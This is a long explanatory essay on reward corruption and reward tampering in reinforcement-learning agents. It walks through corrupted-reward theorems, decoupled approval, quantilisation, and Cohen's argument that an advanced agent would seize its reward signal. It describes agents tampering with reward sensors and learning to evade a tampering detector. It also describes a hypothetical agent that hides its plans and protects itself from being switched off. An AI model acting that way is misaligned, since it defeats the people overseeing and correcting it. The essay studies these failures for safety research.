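The chess player's constraint removes the motive for breaking a sensor, but sensors also fail by accident. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose reward is wrong in some places and who don't know which ones. In one example, a house robot wanders into the shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot didn't plan to deceive itself, but an ordinary reinforcement learner would stay in the shower because the reported reward is highest there.

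### The corruption function

The model has a finite set of states. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function Cₛ turns it into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

The sensor works in the kitchen, where Cₛ(r) = r, but in the shower Cₛ(r) = 1 for every r. The agent knows its current state and observes R̂(s), but it never observes R(s) or the corruption function.

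Several known failures fit this form. In one, an agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. The corruption function in this case raises the observed reward on the loop and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true reward never differ by more than a small amount, but all their examples violate that assumption.

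This kind of corruption is harder to handle than corruption that occurs at random. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), chance determines whether each reward is an uncorrupted sample or one that an adversary may have chosen. Every state therefore keeps producing some uncorrupted samples, whereas in the shower every sample is wrong.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy would have earned in the same world. Since the agent doesn't know which world it is in, they judge it by its highest regret in any world it might face.

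### Every explanation has a mirror image

If the sensor could be wrong in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. The proof pairs each possible world with an opposite one. If a world has true reward R and corruption function C, its opposite has true reward 1 − R(s) in every state s, and a corruption function that first converts this back to R(s) and then applies C. The sensor gives the same readings in both worlds, so the agent behaves the same way in both.

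Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen, where the robot bakes cakes. In one possible world, the kitchen reading is correct but the shower is worth 0. In the mirror world, the shower is worth 1 and baking is worth only 0.2, which the sensor reports as 0.8. The table gives the robot's true reward over 100 steps.

| What the robot does | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror world | Highest regret |
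|---|---|---|---|
| Bakes all the time | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Showers all the time | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Splits its time equally | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The two rewards in each row add up to 100, because a step worth R in one world is worth 1 − R in the other. In general, let M and m be the most and the least true reward any policy can earn in the first world over t steps, and let G be what the agent earns there. Its regret in that world is M − G. In the mirror world, the best policy earns t − m and the agent earns t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2.

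If the first world is the one where M − m is largest, that gap is also the highest regret any agent could suffer, so no agent can guarantee regret below half of the worst possible. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. They don't find it surprising, because if every corruption is possible, the readings have no connection with the true reward. A designer has to assume something about how the sensor fails.

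### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Everitt and colleagues then add assumptions that make the problem much easier. Some states may be safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensor. Of the other n states, which they call risky, at most q are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can stay in any state. Good states are also common. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

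Two agents face this easier problem. One maximises observed reward. The other, a reward-as-evidence agent, accounts for the possibility that some readings are corrupt and maximises expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that if at least two states may be corrupt, both agents can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, which is almost the maximum.

A house has ten risky rooms with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of the rooms are corrupt. The reward-as-evidence agent visits them all and settles on one, say the room that reads 1. Another possible house gives the same readings, but the room that reads 1 is really worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two readings are wrong in this house, and good rooms are just as common. The agent chooses the same room because it gets the same readings. It earns 0.1 per step when it could have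 earned 1, so its regret is 0.9, or 1 − 1/10. With 100 rooms, the regret would be 0.99.

Changing the prior only changes which houses the agent fails in. An agent that distrusts perfect readings might prefer the room that reads 0.8, but in some possible house that room is worth 0.1. The proof assumes that the agent ends up with a single favourite in at least one possible world, which is true for nearly all priors.

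This result concerns the worst possible house. The reward-as-evidence agent does as well as any agent could on average across the houses it considers possible, weighted by its own probabilities. If the designers gave it accurate probabilities for how the sensor fails, it may do well in practice. The vacuum cleaner that recognised its own forged rating had such probabilities. The robot in the house cannot learn them from rewards alone, because nothing it observes distinguishes a room where the sensor fails from a room where the sensor works and gives the same reading. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet".

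### Checking one room from another

With ordinary reward, the robot learns about the shower only while standing in it, using the sensor that the shower has just short-circuited, so no other evidence can contradict the reading. Everitt and colleagues call a set-up decoupled reinforcement learning if the agent can learn about one state while in another. In state s, the agent receives a report on the value of a randomly chosen state, or a blank if that value isn't observable from s. In this setting, a corrupt state is one from which the reports may be wrong.

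Their smallest example has two rooms, A and B, each worth either 0 or 1. At most one of the rooms is corrupt.

| Feedback | Reports received in A | Reports received in B | Possible true values of (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | A is 0, B is 1 | A is 0, B is 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary reward | A is 0 | B is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the two rooms agree on both values. The agent knows that at most one room is corrupt, so these values must be true. With ordinary reward, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both rooms to be corrupt. The true values could still be (0, 0) if B is corrupt, or (1, 1) if A is.

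The general theorem says that the agent can learn every true reward if each state can be observed either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that may be corrupt. The agent can trust a report from a safe state. Without one, it takes a majority vote. If up to three states may be corrupt, seven observers are enough, because at least four of them report the truth.

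The two rooms in the table don't meet this condition, since two observers are not more than 2 × 1. The agent could work out the answer only because their reports happened to agree. If the reports had differed, the agent could have inferred that one room was corrupt, but not which one.

When the condition holds, the reward-as-evidence agent's average regret falls to zero in the long run. In the proof, however, the agent explores at random until it has received information about every state from every place. The expected time this takes is at most 4D|A|²ᴰ|S|³, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and D the longest expected journey between two states. For ten rooms, four actions and a D of five steps, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that explores more sensibly should need far fewer, but the theorem is still of little use for a robot that has to act before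 it has explored.

Everitt and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback:

- Ordinary reward meets the condition only if there is no corruption at all, because each state is observable only from itself.
- Watching a human act tells the agent something about the states that the human could reach from there. Few places may offer evidence about any given state, so this is a borderline case.
- Stories can describe almost any situation, and the agent can hear them in many places, so a majority vote is realistic.
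- Careful evaluations by a supervisor can cover any situation and can take place in the laboratory, which counts as a safe state.

They recommend combining several sources, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good use of its time.

The theorem covers faults that depend on where the agent is, but not a prejudice found in all the stories or a mistake the supervisor makes in every evaluation. If every state is corrupt in a consistent way, the agent's evidence looks the same as if no state were corrupt.

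### A robot that misreads a human

Everitt and colleagues constructed a case in which corrupt evidence makes an agent fail in an assistance game, where a machine infers a human's goal from what the human does. Before this work, some AI safety researchers argued that such an agent is safe from corrupt evidence because it has no incentive to corrupt that evidence itself. Others thought it was as vulnerable as an ordinary reward learner, since it also depends on its sensors.

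The two states can be pictured as a kitchen and a bathroom. The robot can choose the kitchen, choose the bathroom, or wait and let the human's action influence where they end up. The human prefers the kitchen. In the bathroom, the robot misreads the human, perhaps because of steam on its camera, and always sees the action that means "stay here". When the robot waits in the bathroom, they end up in the kitchen half the time.

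Two explanations fit everything the robot sees. In the first, the human prefers the kitchen and keeps trying to leave the bathroom, but the robot misreads these attempts, and they succeed only half the time. In the second, the human prefers the bathroom, the robot sees correctly, and the human's attempts to stay there fail half the time. Waiting in the kitchen can't show the robot which explanation is true, because the human's actions there don't affect where they go next and so reveal no preference. If the robot reasonably considers working sensors more likely than broken ones, it concludes that the human prefers the bathroom, chooses the bathroom at every step, and suffers the maximum regret.

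The robot does not aim to be deceived and reasons correctly from what it sees. It goes wrong because all its evidence about the two rooms passes through the corrupt one. The example is more contrived than the shower, since both explanations fit only for particular odds of moving between the rooms, and Everitt and colleagues accept that agents of this kind may be less vulnerable than ordinary reward learners. Requiring several sources of evidence would help only if they can fail separately, since observations from three steamy bathrooms, for example, could all be wrong in the same way and appear to confirm one another.

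### Asking about actions the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupling into a method for training neural networks. A supervisor scores actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, and the agent tries to earn approval only for its next action. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

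Suppose the agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. Working deserves a score of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score that arrives. An ordinary agent receives 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. The decoupled agent tampers half the time, whichever action it asks about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to the scores for both actions. Its average scores are therefore 1 + 5 = 6 for working and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering, and it learns to work.

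The proof for policy gradients, a common training method, follows the same reasoning. Let k be the action in the question, d its deserved score and c the amount that tampering adds. Let g(k) be the change to the network's parameters that would make k more likely. The average update is proportional to

E[(d + c) g(k)] = E[d g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)] = E[d g(k)]

The first step holds because c depends on the action carried out, g(k) depends on the action in the question, and the agent draws these two actions independently. The second holds because g(k) averages to zero, since the probabilities of all actions must still add up to 1. The corruption therefore disappears from the average update.

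Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The world stores each score as the distance between two physical blocks, which the agent can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
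| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learner given the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement comes from approval alone. An agent that maximizes only its next score has no reason to seek out the blocks, though it still throws a block if it passes one on its way to an apple. Decoupling removes most of the remaining tampering. A detector is a more obvious remedy, but an agent can learn to evade it. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separately trained agent, but the agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and went undetected in 46% of episodes.

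The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to a score whichever action the supervisor is asked to score. An action that raises only its own score would violate this assumption, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong for many real settings. If a fault replaces every score with the same constant, the agent can't learn from the scores. In the experiment, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards. At the rate these agents learned, a human supervisor would have to spend roughly 100 million steps judging actions whose results nobody saw.

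### Whether a language model uses the cross-check

The theorems assume an agent that reasons perfectly from its evidence. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) tested whether language models use the kind of extra evidence that Everitt and colleagues recommend. In a simple game, one of two options pays a point and a scorekeeper reports each result. After round 4, the payouts may have swapped, the scorekeeper may have started reporting the opposite of every result, or both. A swap with an honest scorekeeper produces the same reports as no swap with a lying one, so the model can't tell which happened from the reports alone, just as in the mirror-image proof. The prompt then adds one independently verified result. If it matches the scorekeeper's report for that round, the scorekeeper is honest.

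The largest model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, caught a lying scorekeeper every time. But it called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed, and 58% of the time when the payouts had swapped. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters made the same errors 26% and 48% of the time. Nik Khah puts most weight on the 38%, because Qwen made no errors in that situation when the prompt stated the answer. The 58% and 48% are less certain, because both models made more mistakes in that situation even when the prompt stated the answer. Nik Khah discounts Llama's 26% because adding the verified result to a prompt that already stated the answer made Llama less accurate. Irrelevant details also affected the answers. When nothing had changed, Qwen correctly judged the scorekeeper honest 84% of the time if the verified result came from round 5, but 40% if it came from round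 6.

These older models had to answer with a single letter without writing out any reasoning, so newer models with room to reason may do much better. The direction of the error still matters, because a robot that wrongly decides a working channel is corrupt will ignore the person trying to correct it.

### Choosing at random among good options

Often the agent has no second source of evidence. Everitt and colleagues then turned to quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor had proposed as a safer alternative to maximising. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from Taylor's institute, MIRI, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilising agent picks at random from the options that score well, so it is unlikely to choose the one whose score is highest for a bad reason.

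In the corrupt reward model, the agent first visits every state. It then picks one at random from all the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The robot would list rewarding activities and, because the shower is only one of them, would probably end up doing something else.

The bound on its regret takes a few steps. Suppose K states reach the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least δ(1 − q/K). Since good states are common, K is at least (1 − δ)|S|, where |S| is the total number of states. The expected true reward is then at least

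δ(1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

A higher threshold makes each honest choice better but leaves fewer states to choose from, so a corrupt one is more likely to come up. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives an average regret of at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the bound on regret is about 0.06. With one corrupt state in 1,000, for example, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 32 states reach it. The agent loses about 3% of the reward by accepting slightly worse states, and about another 3% to the chance of picking the corrupt one. Both maximising agents can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions. The bound rises quickly, to 0.36 when 4% of the states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are.

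Choosing at random offers some protection because an agent that always takes the highest reading is likely to find the shower and the lagoon, which attract it because their readings are wrong. Random choice wouldn't protect the agent if corrupt states were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is usually fast but very slow on certain inputs. Shuffling the input first protects it from anyone who supplies those inputs on purpose.

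Ordinary ways of adding randomness don't give the same protection as quantilising. Suppose one action leads to a state where the sensor is accurate and the reward is just below 1, and many other actions lead to a single corrupt state where the sensor reads 1. An agent that occasionally takes a random action will usually end up in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. A quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states, so it picks the accurate one half the time.

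The simple version works only if the agent can stay in whichever state it chooses. An agent that has to keep moving must instead choose among policies that draw their rewards from different states. Otherwise, the policies could all be different routes to the same shower. Everitt and colleagues define an agent that does this and prove a bound for it, but the bound is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling, and they consider the algorithm too demanding to run in practice. They expect quantilisation to suit the boat race, because circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent that accepted the lower score could choose among many winning policies.

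### The gridworld test

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table shows the average true reward per step.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
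|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning, which favours higher-valued actions at random | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and received an observed reward of about 0.92. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agent's observed reward was about the same as Q-learning's, but its true reward reached 0.765. With one goal tile and the strictest threshold, its true reward was only 0.049, barely better than softmax.

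A low score is expected when there are as many corrupt tiles as good ones. None of the three grids meets the theorem's condition that good states are common, which would require at least five tiles worth 0.8 or more. But with one goal tile, all three thresholds leave the same two candidates, the goal and the corrupt tile, so the agent as defined should reach the goal half the time and average about 0.45, far more than the 0.049 it scored. The same calculation gives 0.60 for two goal tiles and 0.72 for four, which are close to the actual results. The program probably differed from the agent's definition in some way that mattered when goals were scarce.

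The runs also varied widely, which the averages don't show. With four goal tiles, the standard deviation was between 0.32 and 0.39. An agent that follows the definition chooses a tile once and stays there, so about one run in five would end on the corrupt tile for good. That is a good gamble if many robots face the same choice and each mistake does little harm. It is much less attractive for a single robot in an emergency, which can choose only once. The robot must also have visited every state beforehand, which is possible only if no state does lasting harm.

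### Which options the agent picks from

Taylor's original quantiliser weights options by a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and samples from the best-scoring fraction f of that distribution. Its average hidden damage is at most 1/f times that of the base distribution. For example, an agent that samples from the top 10% of human actions does, on average, at most ten times as much hidden damage as a person would. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and ask where a trusted base distribution would come from.

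A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how much the choice of fraction matters. A language model has three possible outputs, with base probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Maximising the score selects the third output, worth 0.4. Sampling from the base distribution gives an average true value of 0.74. A quantiliser that samples from the top-scoring half picks the first output 96% of the time and the third 4% of the time, for an average of 0.88. If it sampled from only the top 2%, it would always pick the third output and do as badly as the maximiser.

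The method works here because the misleading output is rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed scores on five possible outputs, starting from an average true reward of 0.31. When the score overrates rare outputs, stronger selection first raises the true reward to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. When the score overrates the most common output, selection lowers the true reward from the start. No setting of f helps in that case, and the agent would do better to imitate the base distribution. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related general result, that some proxy reward improves on present performance if the agent optimises it weakly enough, however little information designers can convey about what they want.

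Language models often generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how this can raise the score while true quality falls, and finds that favouring high scores less strongly reduces the problem. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilisation, as a general safeguard for advanced AI, would weaken an agent's planning in general and is unlikely to be worth this loss. It instead suggests methods that limit how far ahead an agent is trained to seek reward. One of these, *MONA* (2025), trains the agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. Like the approval agents in the apple world, the agent gets no credit for a long scheme unless the overseer approves of each step.

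The most serious objection concerns situations that nobody has seen before. Developers commonly train language models to earn reward while penalising them for straying too far from a base model that imitates human text. This method is closely related to quantilisation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why it can fail. In a new situation, a good imitator is uncertain what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions that they would never take. The reward-seeking agent can then choose those actions with little penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. More human data barely helps, because new simple events keep occurring.

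A quantiliser built on the same imitator would have the same weakness. If the imitator gives a 0.1% chance to a plan that no person would follow, and that plan has the highest score, an agent that samples from the top 1% will follow it a tenth of the time. An emergency is likely to be such a new situation. Cohen and colleagues propose a base model that requests help from a person when its prediction of what a trusted person would do is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but it needs someone who can answer in time. An exact version would also take too much computation, and they had no practical approximation to test.

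## A number on a box and what it stands for

The robot in the house went wrong because its sensor failed in the shower. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent whose reward has been accurate every time. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent may still conclude that the reward itself is the goal, and then try to take control of it.

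### Two explanations of the same record

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Real designers have no such box, so the example makes their problem easier than it is. Even with the box, they couldn't give the agent a complete model of the real world, as programmers can for chess, so the agent would have to learn how its actions affect its reward.

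Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. The reward equals the number on the box under the distal model and the number the camera records under the proximal model. The two numbers have always matched because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. The agent could also consider later links in the causal chain, such as the signal in a particular wire, but two hypotheses are enough for the argument.

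The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box reads 0.4, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The camera reads the card, so the reward is 1. Suppose the agent's prior was 0.9 for the distal model and 0.1 for the proximal model. This result had a probability of 0 under the distal model, so by Bayes' rule the proximal model now has a probability of 1.

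Any test of this kind will have the same result, because the reward always reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate a message from what it refers to. People send a high reward because something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

The vacuum cleaner that recognised its own forged rating learned nothing from it, because both of its candidate goals were about what the owner wanted. The box agent has another candidate goal, the incoming number itself, and covering the camera produces real evidence for that goal. Treating reward as evidence therefore doesn't protect an agent if one of its candidate goals is the reward itself.

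### When the test is worth running

A simplified calculation shows when a rational agent would bother with the card. Suppose that honest work keeps the box at 0.6, while the card would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is right. The test takes one step and costs at most that step's reward of 0.6. If p is the probability of the proximal model and N is the number of steps left, the test is worth running when

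p × 0.4 × (N − 1) > 0.6

With p = 0.1, the agent should run the test if it has more than 16 steps left. If p is one in a billion, it would need about 1.5 billion steps.

Once the test favours the proximal model, the agent aims to keep the camera seeing a 1. Just leaving the card in place is a poor plan because someone would notice and switch the agent off. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that an agent that plans far ahead gains something by raising its chance of lasting reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, so it always has a use for more protection, even against comets. This protection takes energy that people need for things like growing food. The agent would also have a reason to hide its plans until nobody could stop it.

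Cohen doubts that other advanced agents would prevent this. If they would also seize their rewards given the chance, the first agent could offer to secure everyone's reward, and the others would have no reason to refuse.

### The six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its unknown environment works at least as well as a human does.
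2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on that understanding.
3. An advanced agent probably doesn't have a large inductive bias (a strong initial preference among hypotheses) against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one.
4. Experiments that would distinguish the two models are possible, and they cost little according to both models.
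5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent has a reason to take control of its reward, and the last two imply that it would likely succeed. The third and fourth matter most because they determine p and how much reward the agent gives up to run the test in the calculation above. The sixth is nearly true by definition, since Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean capable of taking over the world if it tried. Cohen doesn't claim that human-level AI would pose this danger.

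In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gave deliberately optimistic estimates of how often each assumption would fail among extremely advanced agents whose developers did not try to avoid that assumption.

| Assumption | Share of agents | Probability that it fails for at least that share | Probability that it fails for at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
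| 1. Forming hypotheses | 5% | 10% | Not given |
| 2. Rational learning | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 3. No large bias | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| 4. Cheap tests | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| 5. Rich actions | 10% | 15% | Not given |
| 6. Winning the game | 1% | 5% | Not given |

A single agent that meets all six could be enough for a catastrophe. Cohen gives only a 10% chance that every agent violates at least one of them by luck. After including the chances that laws, other interventions or universal caution prevent a catastrophe, Cohen puts the risk of an existential one at at least 39%. This estimate depends on personal judgements about politics and technology as well as on the box argument, so someone could accept the argument and reach a very different number.

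### An apricot on a plate

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the same gap between signal and goal in Arbital's *Environmental goals*. A person wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate, and presses a reward button whenever they see an apricot there. This works as long as putting a real apricot on the plate is the only effective way to get the reward. A more capable agent might make fake apricots, take over the button, or alter the signal between the button and itself. The designers want something to be true of the world, but they can only train the agent through its inputs.

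The box agent discovers the gap by experiment. In a toy problem Yudkowsky proposes, growth in the agent's abilities is enough to open the gap. The designers at first restrict the agent's actions so that it gets the reward exactly when there is an apricot on the plate. They then remove the restriction, which gives the agent easier ways to get the same reward. An agent would solve the problem if it used its new freedom to produce apricots more effectively.

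Designers could add a second signal that marks fake ways of earning the reward. They would widen the agent's range of action several times with this signal on, then turn it off and see whether the agent has learned to avoid tampering in general. Yudkowsky thinks this is easier to try than teaching the agent to identify the apricot as the cause of its reward, but suspects that it treats a deep problem in an ad hoc way. The agent may learn only not to tamper with the button. If a stranger started pressing the button, the agent might stop caring about apricots. The second signal is also an input, so a capable enough agent could eventually tamper with it too.

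### Goals that behaviour doesn't reveal

The magic box at least displays the right number. Without one, designers might have the agent infer people's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into a policy π:

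p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes as well as their good reasoning. Even if the agent knows the policy π perfectly, it can't work out the reward function R, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same policy.

Suppose someone puts an apricot on a plate every morning and occasionally drops it. At least three odd explanations fit:

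- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, including dropping the apricot, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always chooses the worst action by their own standards.
- The person wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever they wanted.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three odd explanations, so these are among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible explanation of the person to be more complex, because it would also have to separate goals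 from mistakes.

Another account of about the same complexity fits the same behaviour as the sensible one. If we reverse the reward function and have the planner reverse whatever it is given, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. An agent that accepted this account would have the person's goals exactly backwards. These results depend on measuring complexity with a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation the shortest.

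Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to supply "normative assumptions" about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

This weakens one hope for avoiding the box problem, that the intended goal will be the simplest explanation of the evidence. That may be true in some settings, but it isn't guaranteed. An experiment can settle the box agent's question, though in favour of the wrong answer, whereas an agent that already knows a person's policy can't settle its question by observing that person further.

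### Means mistaken for ends

An agent can also go wrong by treating a step towards a goal as the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to interpret the choice. If Alice likes vegetables, they are a terminal goal (an end in themselves), and the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, they are an instrumental goal (a means to health), and the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

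The paper's main example shows how much harm a small confusion can do. An agent moves between three states: a common state worth 0, a means worth −1, and an end worth a large amount, M. From the common state, each attempt to reach the means succeeds with a small probability ε. From the means, the agent can stay or go on to the end. From the end, it returns to the common state.

For instance, let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the agent has learned a proxy reward that is correct except that it assigns the means a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, a full cycle earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the means earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

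Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by a number β between 0 and 1. Up to a change of scale or a constant, the proxy is

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where reward is what a state is worth in itself, and value also includes what the agent can expect to earn afterwards, compared with its long-run average. In the example with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a β of just over 6% is enough to trap the agent at the means. The means has a low reward but a high value, because the end is only one step away.

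A common training method can produce this confusion. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes they choose the clip with more reward. But people also consider where each clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, each clip shows a single step, and the comparisons link all the states, then with enough data the algorithm learns value instead of reward. In the three-state example, this error traps the agent even if M is only slightly above 1, provided ε is small.

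In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent failed in a similar way. It had to use a ladder to get a key, but its learned reward function also favoured climbing the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues imagine the same failure in an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment may begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the AI earns reward for each short success, and cured patients no longer need the AI, it could repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

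Their theorems about severe harm cover only the three-state example. They expect the problem elsewhere if high-reward states are hard to revisit and some states with low reward but high value are easy to revisit. This agent treats a step that comes before the goal as the goal itself, whereas the box agent makes that mistake with a report that comes afterward. This agent's error requires no experiment or great intelligence, so it can affect agents far too weak to satisfy Cohen's assumptions.

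### What if the agent starts with the right idea?

Some people reply that the third assumption is false because the agent will strongly favour the intended goal from the start. Cohen accepts this for an agent that has only played chess. "Reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer running the game, and a memory cell that records the result. If the agent halves a hypothesis's prior for every extra bit in its description, 30 extra bits reduce the prior by a factor of about a billion, and the test is no longer worth running.

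Cohen answers that most economically useful agents will have to understand the real world anyway. An agent that already has a detailed model of cameras and computers needs little extra information to describe the proximal model. People can sometimes avoid the need for real-world understanding by giving an agent a narrow problem, as with the protein-structure program AlphaFold. But Cohen argues that a very advanced agent could find such problems better than its designers could, so they would have little reason to confine it to one.

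Cohen adds that an agent that rejects a reasonable hypothesis without evidence is probably dogmatic about others too, which would make it less capable. This is less convincing, because someone who agrees to water a neighbour's plants doesn't seriously consider that the real goal might be to show the neighbour green leaves on a video call, and that doesn't make them a poor reasoner in general. The harder question is how to give a machine that bias.

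Designers could also give the agent more data. In the Hear This Idea interview, one of the hosts suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. If someone marked them by pressing a button, a revised proximal model would still fit, in which the reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody has pressed the button. This model is a little more complex, and Cohen wants researchers to find out whether enough such additions could make the agent dismiss the proximal model.

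More detailed feedback has a similar limit. For example, people could score imagined sequences of actions and observations, including ones where the agent hides what it has done. But if the observations look normal, the scorers can't see the harm. The agent would then learn to make its record look good to them.

Current-reward-function optimisation avoids some of this uncertainty, because the agent has its reward function from the start. Everitt and colleagues would use that function to score the agent's beliefs about the world, to keep the agent from faking what it sees. Cohen thinks this requires a perfect world model written by hand, which designers can't provide.

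### Preventing the test

Another way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to make the test impossible, which denies the fourth assumption. Suppose an agent learns from its rewards for a while and then stops seeing them, but still tries to maximise the reward it would have received. It can no longer learn anything by covering the camera. Cohen acknowledges that the original argument needed the test to be possible as well as low in cost, and treats an impossible test as having infinite cost.

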